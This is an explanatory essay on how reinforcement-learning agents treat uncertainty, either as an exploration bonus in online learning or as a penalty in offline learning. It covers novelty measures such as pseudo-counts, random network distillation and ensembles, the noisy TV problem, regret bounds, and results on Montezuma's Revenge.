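# When novelty should attract an optimizing agent and when it should repel it

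## One uncertainty estimate, used as a bonus or as a penalty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards how to act. The agent might be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model in training. After an action, it receives a reward, a number for how well things went. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action. The agent has to estimate these values from noisy data, and it usually has plenty of data about some actions and hardly any about others.

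A common way to handle poorly known actions is to pair each value estimate with a second number that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Some algorithms add this number to the estimate, which makes unfamiliar actions look better than the data alone suggest, while others subtract it, which makes them look worse. Both kinds have mathematical guarantees and do well in experiments, which would be surprising if uncertainty always counted in an action's favor or always counted against it.

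Sometimes the number really is the same one. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, started from the bonuses that other researchers had used to push agents toward unknown actions, and subtracted such a bonus instead. The resulting agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did the same with a well-known exploration tool that needs no count of past trials, because a neural network's prediction error stands in for the count. And Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, print both uses in a single formula: a bonus b, scaled by a constant λ, enters with a plus sign in one setting and a minus sign in the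 other. (The plus goes on the action just taken and the minus on the action that comes next, but b is the same kind of quantity in both.)

Recent papers use both the bonus and the penalty. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) describes a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, in which separate "explorer" models earn a bonus for novel solutions. The method reached a mean score of 48.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6 for the standard training. A month later, *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) described an agent that scores each action by its estimated value minus 0.75 standard deviations.

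Uncertainty seems to both attract and repel people too. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) proposed in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* that uncertainty creates two conflicting motives, to learn about the unknown because it may hold new rewards and to avoid it because it may be dangerous.

### Where the data come from

The simplest setting for the problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options. Each option gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average, and the agent observes only the reward from the option it picked. Its choices don't affect which options it will have later.

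Even here the agent must choose between exploiting, which means taking the option that looks best so far, and exploring, which means trying a less familiar option to learn more. Exploring often reduces reward now, and any benefit comes later. Researchers use the term regret for the reward an agent loses compared with a stated standard. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard of always playing the best option. If the best machine pays 0.80 on average and the agent spends ten plays on one that averages 0.60, its regret is 2.

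Whether exploring is worthwhile depends partly on the horizon, the number of remaining decisions in which the agent can use what it learns now. A tourist on the last night of a trip has little reason to try restaurants for future visits. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, give a version of this argument for children, who may benefit from exploring more because they know less than adults and have longer to use what they find out.

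So far the agent has been collecting its own data, which is called online learning. In offline learning, the agent gets a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and has to work out a policy without trying anything. Rezaeifar and colleagues point to healthcare, autonomous driving and education as fields where gathering fresh data by trial and error may be infeasible. Offline learning depends on the dataset's coverage, which is how well it samples the options or behaviour one wants to judge. A hospital's records may hold thousands of cases of the usual treatment and only three of an unusual one, and the algorithm can't collect more.

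According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), adding the uncertainty sends the agent outside the region its data cover, while subtracting it keeps the agent inside. Another survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), links the choice of sign to whether the agent can visit the uncertain region and collect data there, which an online agent can do and an offline agent cannot.

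The online–offline distinction is separate from the one between training and deployment. Data change the policy during training, and people use the trained system during deployment. An agent can train and explore online in a simulator, then be deployed with its policy frozen, so that it no longer learns from its mistakes. Conditions may also have changed since training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention medical images from different machines and hospitals, and speech recognition for new accents.

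### Novelty, uncertainty and chance

The title question is about novelty, but the algorithms mostly use uncertainty. The two usually occur together, and much of the literature doesn't clearly distinguish them. Novelty is how unlike past experience a situation, action or output is, while uncertainty is how poorly one can predict or evaluate it. A new branch of a chain restaurant is novel to someone who has never been there, even though they already know the menu. Nussenbaum and colleagues give an example of something familiar but uncertain, in which a shopper buys a familiar toy as a gift and has little idea how much the recipient will like it.

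Machine-learning systems show the same gap between novelty and uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe a classifier that has seen only cats and dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, so the measured uncertainty is low even though the picture is novel. They also found that image classifiers were unusually uncertain about pictures containing several objects, even though these pictures came from the dataset the classifiers were trained on. So an agent that avoids whatever it is uncertain about will not necessarily avoid what is new to it.

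Surprise is a third notion, which *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes from novelty. In their account, a thing is novel when nothing in memory is close enough to it, and surprising when it contradicts a prediction. A locked car door is familiar, but it surprises a driver who thought the key had just unlocked it.

The experiment by Nussenbaum and colleagues suggests that people respond differently to novelty and uncertainty. They had 122 people aged 8 to 27 search for coins in hiding places. In each round after the first, two of the three places were familiar from earlier rounds and one was new. The experimenters reset the odds of finding a coin every round and told the participants so, which meant that every place started the round equally uncertain but only one was novel. When two places had nearly the same expected payoff, participants chose the more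 novel one 58.7% of the time and the more uncertain one 46.2% of the time. In effect, they gave novelty a positive weight and uncertainty a negative one, a difference that a single measure of unfamiliarity would have hidden.

Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data does not reduce. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for dice. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. After 10,000 plays, an agent knows the machine's average payoff to within about half a percentage point, so very little epistemic uncertainty remains, but it can predict the next payoff no better than a coin toss. Exploration can reduce only the epistemic part, so an agent that earned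 a bonus for aleatoric uncertainty could keep playing the machine forever.

The line between randomness and missing knowledge is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* uses the example of the coin toss. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty can count as randomness under one model and as missing knowledge under another.

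Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a problem that bears more directly on whether uncertainty should be a bonus or a penalty. Suppose that all of an agent's data come from one place, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second place, a hidden switch fixes the outcome. The agent is uncertain about the second place only because it does not know the switch's position, so its uncertainty is epistemic. A million more observations from the first place would not reduce that uncertainty, but one observation from the second would eliminate it. Young concludes that it makes no sense to call uncertainty reducible without saying which data one could get. The claim that more data would reduce the uncertainty therefore has to include data from somewhere new, which an exploring agent can collect but an offline agent may never have.

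### The signed rule

One line of arithmetic covers both families of algorithms:

score = estimate + w × uncertainty

The agent computes this score for each option and picks the one with the highest score. The novelty weight w gives unfamiliar options a bonus when it is positive and a penalty when it is negative. Its name follows common usage, but w multiplies an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, with all the caveats above.

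In a bandit, the natural estimate is the option's average reward so far, and its uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of past trials, n. So the rule becomes:

score = average so far + w/√n

The square root appears because the typical error of an average falls in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many trials halve the error. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study this rule in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, writing α for w. With a suitable positive weight, the agent chooses by the upper end of the plausible range of each option's value, its upper confidence bound (UCB), which researchers call optimism. With w at zero, the agent is greedy and chooses by the averages alone. With a suitable negative weight, it chooses by the lower end, the lower confidence bound (LCB), which is called pessimism.

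Suppose option A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and option B has averaged 0.50 over 4. Then 1/√n is 0.10 for A and 0.50 for B.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 | tie |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | A |

The same data and uncertainty estimates lead to opposite choices depending on the weight w. The agent picks B when w is above 0.25 and A when it is below. This threshold is A's lead in average reward (0.10) divided by the difference in uncertainty (0.40). Even with a small positive weight, such as 0.1, the agent still picks the familiar option, A. The threshold would be higher if A's lead were larger or if B had a longer record.

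The weights in proofs tend to be much larger than 1. In Chen and colleagues' online rule, w is √(2 log(T²/δ)), where T is the number of rounds and δ is a small number that limits how often the confidence bounds may fail. With δ = 0.05, w is about 5.8 for 1,000 rounds and about 7.8 for a million. Their offline rule subtracts almost the same term, √(2 log(4A/δ))/√n, where A is now the number of options. With two options and the same δ, w is about −3.2. These figures assume rewards with a standard deviation of 1, so they do not transfer directly to other problems. Practitioners often use weights closer to zero.

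The weight also matters less as data accumulate. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* compares its −0.75 rule with a rule that ignores uncertainty, on a task where the data covered one action poorly. At the smallest sample size, the penalty cut the share of cases in which the agent chose that action from 49% to 23%. At the largest, it cut the share from 2% to 0.1%, and its advantage in reward had shrunk from 0.053 to 0.004.

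In some systems the change of sign is an explicit setting. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei et al., 2024) trains language models on human judgments of which of two answers is better. Its formula contains a variable called "sign", which is 1 when new judgments keep arriving during training and −1 when the judgments are a fixed collection. Because uncertainty is very hard to compute for a large neural network, the method instead tilts the estimated reward toward versions under which the model could score highly when the sign is 1, and away from them when it is −1.

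"Add online, subtract offline" is a good first approximation, but I​t cannot be the whole answer. Xiao and colleagues proved that on fixed data a whole range of weights, positive, zero and negative, shares one worst-case guarantee, so the case for the minus sign needs more than the absence of new data. And an online agent that can wreck its equipment has a reason for caution that the approximation leaves out. In the example, whether to pick B turns on four questions about the agent's situation:

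- Is feedback coming? Rezaeifar and colleagues call online learning self-correcting, because an agent that overrates an action will try it and see the real result. With w = 1, if B keeps averaging 0.50, its score falls level with A's 0.70 once B has 25 trials. In a fixed dataset B stays at 4 trials, and nothing corrects a score that was half bonus to begin with.
- How much time is left? If B turns out to be worth 0.80, the discovery is worth a great deal with 1,000 choices to go and almost nothing with one.
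- Can harm be undone? A disappointing payoff from B is a small price for information, unless B is the kind of option that ends the agent's chances of earning anything later.
- Can the reward be trusted here? The averages of 0.60 and 0.50 mean something only if the reward measures what people actually want. A reward signal that works well on familiar cases may be wrong on new ones, and then even immediate feedback could confirm the mistake.

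## How novelty is measured

The rule "score = estimate + w × uncertainty" needs a number for the uncertainty, which the slot-machine example got by counting past trials. Counting fails for a robot's camera or a video game, where the agent almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. Researchers have built several other measures, but some of them stay high for things that no amount of experience would make familiar.

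### Counts and pseudo-counts

In a small world, the agent can count how often it has taken each action in each situation, or state, and use 1/√n as before. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that in a large world this count is almost always zero. If one car on the screen moves by a pixel, that is a new state, and by this count it is no more familiar than a screen from a different game.

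Their remedy is the pseudo-count. It needs a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. The algorithm records the probability ρ of the current state, trains the model on that state once, and records the new probability ρ′. One more example changes the probability of a rare state a lot, in proportion, and that of a common state hardly at all. With a real tally of N visits among n, the two probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

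N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A rise from 2% to 3% gives a pseudo-count of about 1.9, while a rise from 2% to 2.1% gives about 19.6. Bellemare and colleagues used 1/√(N + 0.01) as the uncertainty, with w = 0.05, so a completely new state received a bonus of 0.5. They tested this bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long stretches of traps between rewards, where most earlier agents scored close to zero. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

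Pseudo-counts can be far from the real counts. In a test on the game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, the agent visited the starting position about 140,000 times and the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts put the two in the right order but were only a fraction of the real counts. Pseudo-counts also depend on how the density model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the model's learning rate has to decline over time. Otherwise each new example keeps shifting the probabilities, and old states still look new.

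Measuring novelty by counting also requires choosing what to count. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses a game with butterflies that move at random. The count includes the agent's position and action and the number of butterflies left, but not the butterflies' positions, because there is nothing to learn from their random motion.

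### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another approach is to train a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The measure of novelty is the distance between the predicted observation and the real one, which tends to shrink in situations where the agent has had practice.

Prediction error can be large for reasons other than novelty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: the model has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to predict the outcome, or training has failed to find the best fit. Only the first is a good reason to explore.

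Randomness causes the "noisy TV" problem. A television showing static stays unpredictable, so a bonus for prediction error never runs out and the agent never leaves. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) adds a version in which the agent has a remote control and can produce unpredictable pictures at any time.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tests the problem on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 binary pixels, which stays fixed in one half of the grid and is redrawn at random on every visit in the other. Agents started at the boundary, on the random side, and moved for 35,000 steps, guided only by a novelty bonus. The table gives the error their world models then made on the fixed half, which is the half that can be learned.

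| What earned the bonus | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND error on the image | 6.84 |
| Few visits to a cell | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement in prediction | 2.94 |
| No bonus, random moves | 2.35 |
| RND error on the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |

RND stands for random network distillation, explained below. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. Random moves beat four of the six bonuses, though the grid suits them because it has no obstacles and a random walk soon reaches the learnable half. Visit counts neither draw the agent toward noise nor steer it away, and their results varied the most between runs.

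Rewarding learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error, avoids the noisy TV problem because an agent can't get better at predicting static. The simplest version compares the error on one observation before and after a single training step, but that difference is very noisy, and in the grid this method did worse than random moves. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict what the error was before the world model's latest update, then subtract the current error. Bhaskara and Wang's second network estimates how much error will remain once training is finished, and they subtract that from the current error. Within 400 steps, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level. This was long before the world model predicted well, because it is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to predict it.

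Protecting an agent from noise can reduce how much it explores when there is no noise. Hou and colleagues tested their method on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Without noise, their agent reached 76.5% of the possible states, compared with 91.2% for an agent using ensemble disagreement. When they added an action that replaced the true observation with a random one, their agent reached 67.0% and the ensemble agent reached 61.0%.

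### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues instead had the network predict a quantity that the observation fully determines. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. Novelty is the squared difference between the two lists, which is small for inputs like those the predictor has trained on and usually larger for others. The inputs can be game screens, positions, state–action pairs or the internal features of a reward model, a trained network that scores outputs in place of a human judge.

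"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tests whether prediction error tracks novelty by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The predictor's error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The paper divides the error by a running estimate of its typical scale before using it as a bonus, because raw errors vary so much between games and over training that a single value of w, the bonus's weight, would not have a consistent effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

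RND removes randomness from the prediction target but not from the input. On the grid, every random image was new to the predictor, so an agent using RND on images got stuck much as the prediction-error agent did. Using RND on positions avoided this. RND can also miss novelty, since nothing would count as novel if the predictor matched the target on every input. Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this with the digits. But on simulated robot tasks, Nikulin and colleagues found that a predictor larger than the target sometimes matched it on unfamiliar inputs too.

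For years it was unclear exactly what kind of uncertainty RND measures. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks, half the squared RND error follows the same distribution as the variance among an ensemble of separately trained networks. Real networks are finite, so the theorem explains why RND tends to work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

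### Disagreement, spread and information gain

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so the variance of the predictions can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Ensembles can handle a noisy TV because, after enough static, all the networks learn to predict the same average gray. Until then their predictions may differ, which helps explain the drop from 91.2% to 61.0% in Mountain Car.

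The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on data from a curve that oscillates rapidly in one region. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations similarly, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty there was low, and the networks' errors were counted as noise in the data. The networks also shared one dataset, so their disagreement couldn't measure how much the predictions would vary with another sample. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical uses.

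A Gaussian process can estimate uncertainty without a set of networks. The user chooses a function that gives the similarity k between any two inputs, and the process gives a prediction and a variance for each input. If the variance is 1 everywhere before any data arrive, then after one noise-free observation the variance at another input is 1 − k². That is 0.19 at an input with similarity 0.9 and 0.99 at one with similarity 0.1. Zanger and colleagues give the general formula for many observations, which doesn't include the observed outcomes. For a fixed similarity function, the variance therefore depends only on where the data lie, and a surprising result doesn't increase it. This makes the variance close to a pure measure of novelty, though it is only as good as the similarity function. Exact computation also becomes slow with large datasets, because the work grows with the cube of the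 number of observations, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the work.

*Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear model in which the variance of a prediction is the noise variance plus the epistemic variance, which comes from not knowing the model's parameters. When outcomes are noisy, an agent that seeks the highest total variance instead of the highest epistemic variance can end up at the noisy TV.

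Expected information gain makes a similar separation for predictions of any kind. It measures how much the agent can expect its beliefs about the world to sharpen if it takes an action and sees the result:

expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If both models in an ensemble of two predict a fair coin toss, the average prediction and each model's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain, which is the difference between them, is 0. In Young's example, a hidden switch fixes the outcome. If one model is sure of heads and the other is sure of tails, the average prediction is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the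 expected gain is 1 bit.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that information gain fades to zero as the agent learns how its world works, which leaves it with only the original task to pursue. Prediction error is not guaranteed to fade. In a version of Mountain Car with more noise in some states than others, an agent that planned ahead using expected information gain solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 when it used the entropy of the average prediction. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. Expected gain is also zero when all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake.

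### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Avoiding the noisy TV depends on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and the evidence that current methods can do this is mixed. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes an ensemble of image classifiers for which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so a bonus for the "epistemic" estimate would have been nearly the same as a bonus for noise. But *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.048 when detecting objects in video. This low correlation shows that the two estimates differ, but not that each measures what its name suggests. A more encouraging result is that the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 with larger detectors, while the aleatoric estimate depended mostly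 on the dataset.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the data. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) found that a model trained on one outcome per input could not separate epistemic uncertainty from noise, but that training on two independent outcomes per input made this possible. The noise in the two outcomes is unrelated, so if the model predicts that both will deviate from its estimate in the same direction, the reason must be epistemic uncertainty. An agent in a simulator can often get the second outcome by returning to a state and repeating an action. An offline agent can get one only if its dataset contains repeats.

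### Adding uncertainty along a path

The measures so far apply to single steps, but the value of an action includes all the rewards that follow. Reinforcement learning handles this with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes next. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) shows that attaching a bonus to each step and adding the bonuses up with the same equation overstates the uncertainty of long paths.

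In their example, one action leads to a single reward with variance σ², and the other leads to a chain of H independent rewards, each with variance σ²/H. After n trials of each action, the uncertainty about the total reward is σ/√n for both, because errors along the chain partly cancel out. But the local uncertainty at each link is σ/√(Hn), and adding this up over all H links gives σ√(H/n), which is too large by a factor of √H. With σ = 1, H = 10 and n = 4, the correct uncertainty is 0.50, while the sum is 1.58. The agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the other action before the two bonuses matched.

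The solution is to add variances and take the square root only at the end. O'Donoghue and colleagues' uncertainty Bellman equation does this:

u(now) = local variance + expected u(next)

In the example, ten local variances of 0.025 add up to 0.25, and the square root is 0.50, the correct value. The researchers then simulated a case in which the single reward averaged 1 and the whole chain averaged 0. The agent with summed bonuses took much longer to settle on the better action. Replacing the random exploratory moves of a standard Atari agent with the researchers' method improved its performance on 51 of 57 games.

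The errors cancel only if they are independent. If one mistaken belief distorts every link of the chain in the same way, the errors add up in full, and 1.58 is the right figure.

### What a measuring error costs

None of these measures is fully reliable, and the sign of w determines which mistakes matter most. Option A, which averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and has an uncertainty of 0.10, scores 0.70 when w is 1 and 0.50 when w is −1.

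One kind of error is a false alarm, in which a familiar option looks unfamiliar. If option C has averaged 0.40 over 100 trials but a faulty measure puts its uncertainty at 0.50, the bonus raises C's score to 0.90, and the agent picks it over A, losing about 0.20 per try. More visits usually correct the error. In Bhaskara and Wang's method, for example, if the second network underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there stays high and the agent keeps returning. Each visit gives that network another training example, until its estimate is right and the bonus disappears. The noisy TV is the exception, because more visits don't reduce raw prediction error on static.

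When novelty is penalized, an overestimate of uncertainty can persist. Suppose option D has averaged 0.80 over 100 trials, so it should score 0.70 after the penalty and beat A. If its uncertainty is wrongly measured as 0.50, D scores 0.30 and the agent chooses A instead. When the data are fixed, no new trials of D can correct the error, and the agent gives up about 0.20 every time it chooses. Summing local penalties along a path can also make the agent reject a good long plan because the sum overstates the plan's uncertainty.

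The measure can also miss something new. Option E yielded 0.90 in its only trial, so its uncertainty is 1.00, and with w = −1 it should score −0.10. If the measure gives its uncertainty as 0.10, E scores 0.80 and the agent chooses it, even if its true average is 0.20. An agent with a novelty bonus would have tried E with either figure and soon found out. That agent risks overlooking an option with a mediocre record instead. Option B, which averaged 0.50 over four trials, scores only 0.55 if the measure gives its uncertainty as 0.05. The agent then stays with A and may never learn that B is better.

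Misses are especially harmful under a penalty because the agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose there are 10,000 unfamiliar actions and the measure misses one in a thousand. Ten actions then go unpenalized, and if the estimate for even one of them is far too high, the agent is likely to choose it. A measure that is accurate on average may therefore still fail, and researchers in offline learning have disagreed about whether RND separates familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough to be used as a penalty. Jiménez and colleagues found that common methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty, which is a bigger problem for a penalty than for a bonus.

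## Why a bonus works when mistakes can be corrected

An agent that collects its own data can give up on a good option too soon. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. The agent tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the second option gives 0 on its only trial, and the agent never tries it again. Over 1,000 rounds, this mistake lowers its total reward by about 250. More rounds don't help, because the agent sees only the reward of the option it picks. If it saw both rewards every round, it would soon notice its mistake.

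One remedy is to pick an option at random every so often. This works, but the agent keeps trying options that the data have almost ruled out. A bonus directs its trials to options that could still be the best.

### Earning well or learning

Suppose that each option's true average lies within a distance c of its average so far, where c = w/√n. The upper end of this interval is the option's score under the signed rule with a positive w. If the agent chooses the option with the highest upper end, then:

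true value of best option ≤ its upper end ≤ upper end of chosen option ≤ true value of chosen option + 2c

The first step holds because the best option's interval contains its true value, and the second because the agent chose the option with the highest upper end. The third holds because the chosen option's upper end is c above its average so far, and its true value is at most c below that average. The agent therefore loses at most 2c, where c is half the width of the chosen option's interval. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't know which option is best and has rarely tried that option.

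In the earlier example with w = 1, option A's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70 and option B's from 0 to 1. The agent picks B. At worst, B is worth 0 and A is worth 0.70, so the loss is 0.70, which is within the limit of 1.00. After 25 trials of B, its c is 0.20 and the limit falls to 0.40. Either B gives high rewards, or the agent learns that it doesn't and stops choosing it.

To get the total regret, add up these limits. An option with n trials contributes at most 2w(1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + …), which is less than 4w√n. If K options share T rounds, the sum is largest when each gets T/K trials, so:

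regret ≤ 4w√(KT) + K

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the extra K covers the regret from the first trial of each option, when the agent has no average for it yet. The weight w grows very slowly with T, so the regret is of order √(KT) apart from a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can improve on √(KT) in the worst case.

With ten options, √(KT) is about 316 for 10,000 rounds and 3,162 for a million. Regret grows only tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the average loss per round shrinks. For random exploration, the corresponding figure grows with T^(2/3) and is about 21,500 for a million rounds. Once constants are included, the bonus's actual guarantee is much weaker. With δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the proof requires a w of about 8.2, which limits regret to about 104,000, or 0.10 per round. If the best option has a clear lead, regret grows only with the logarithm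 of T.

Posterior sampling can get this result without a bonus. The agent draws one plausible set of option values from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value in that draw. The drawn values of poorly known options vary widely, so the agent sometimes picks them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a regret of at most √(KT log K) for this method, averaged over the agent's initial beliefs. The agent therefore needs some reason to return to uncertain options, and a positive w is one way to provide it.

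### Planning a route to the unknown

In a bandit problem, the agent can try any option with a single choice, but in a game or a building, it may have to take many steps through familiar places to reach something unknown.

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) illustrates this with a row of seven positions. The agent starts in the middle and can make three moves. The left end gives a small known reward, the right end's reward is unknown, and the positions between them give none. Suppose the known reward is 0.1 and the right end has a bonus of 0.5. An agent that looks for bonuses only one step ahead finds none on either side, so it goes left for the known reward. If the agent instead treats the bonus as a reward and uses the Bellman equation, the last move to the right has a value of 0.5, as do the two moves before it, so the agent goes right from the start.

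The UCBVI algorithm, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, does this for any small world:

value of action = reward + w/√N + expected value of next state

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state. The algorithm caps the value at H, the number of steps in an episode, because the total reward in an episode can't exceed H when each reward is at most 1. The proof works backward from the last step. If the values for the next step are not too low, and the bonus is large enough to cover the error in predicting the next state's value, then the values for this step are not too low either. The values are therefore optimistic at every step, as the upper bound was in the bandit. With a refined bonus, the regret is of order H√(MT), where M is the number of state–action pairs, so it still grows with the square root of T.

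Exploring at random can be hopeless in such problems. In a "deep-sea" example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach the last cell of a grid. With 50 moves, an agent that chose each one by coin toss would need more than a quadrillion episodes on average to get there.

Neural networks make it harder to spread a bonus in this way. In a small world, the algorithm can give every untried action the highest possible value at the start, but a neural network learns that a place carries a bonus only after the agent has been there. As Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, such a bonus can bring the agent back to a place but can't prompt the first visit. They train several networks to reproduce random value functions and add the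 largest error directly to an action's estimated value. This error tends to be high for actions the agent has never tried. Their agent did better than one using random network distillation (RND) on several standard exploration problems.

An agent can also learn the values of rewards and bonuses separately and add them when choosing an action. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that setting w, the weight on the bonus value, to zero then turns off exploration. This matters because, as Caron and colleagues warn, a bonus that never fades can distort the final policy.

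### Results in hard games

RND was a milestone for this approach. Burda and colleagues trained their agent on 128 copies of a game at once, for a total of 1.97 billion frames. It learned separate values for game points and bonuses, and looked further ahead for points than for bonuses. These were the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a prediction-error bonus | 400 |
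| Agent without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier agent | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND agent | 8,152 |

The agent with the prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would end up in. This randomness kept producing the bonus, as a noisy TV would.

RND agents trained without the points in Montezuma's Revenge still found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21 of the 24. But RND made little difference in some other hard games. On Pitfall!, neither the RND agent nor the agent without a bonus found any positive reward. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give points right away. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too weak to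 encourage saving the keys, and the agent rarely did so by chance.

The RND score also reflects techniques other than the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested RND's bonus without those techniques, comparing it with other bonuses on the same base agent. It found that the older pseudo-counts matched the newer methods, reaching 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge within 200 million frames.

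*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses RND's error to guide a search instead of training a policy to seek it. The program plays many copies of the game with mostly random moves and regularly restarts failed copies from the one with the most points, using RND's error to break ties. In terms of the signed rule, w is positive but so small that it matters only when scores are equal. Ties are common because points are rare in these games, and the search failed when the researchers removed RND's error. Policies trained on the routes the search found averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The method needs a simulator that can save and restore the game.

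Optimism is possible without any explicit measure of uncertainty. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, start from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and practices on imagined sequences of events. Normally the model learns only to fit the data. Their version maximizes:

fit to the data + α × reward expected in the model

A small term also keeps the model's predictions varied. Where data are plentiful, changing the predictions would worsen the fit, so α has little effect. Where data are scarce, the predictions can drift toward good outcomes, and the agent then tests whether they are right. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* uses the same idea for language models.

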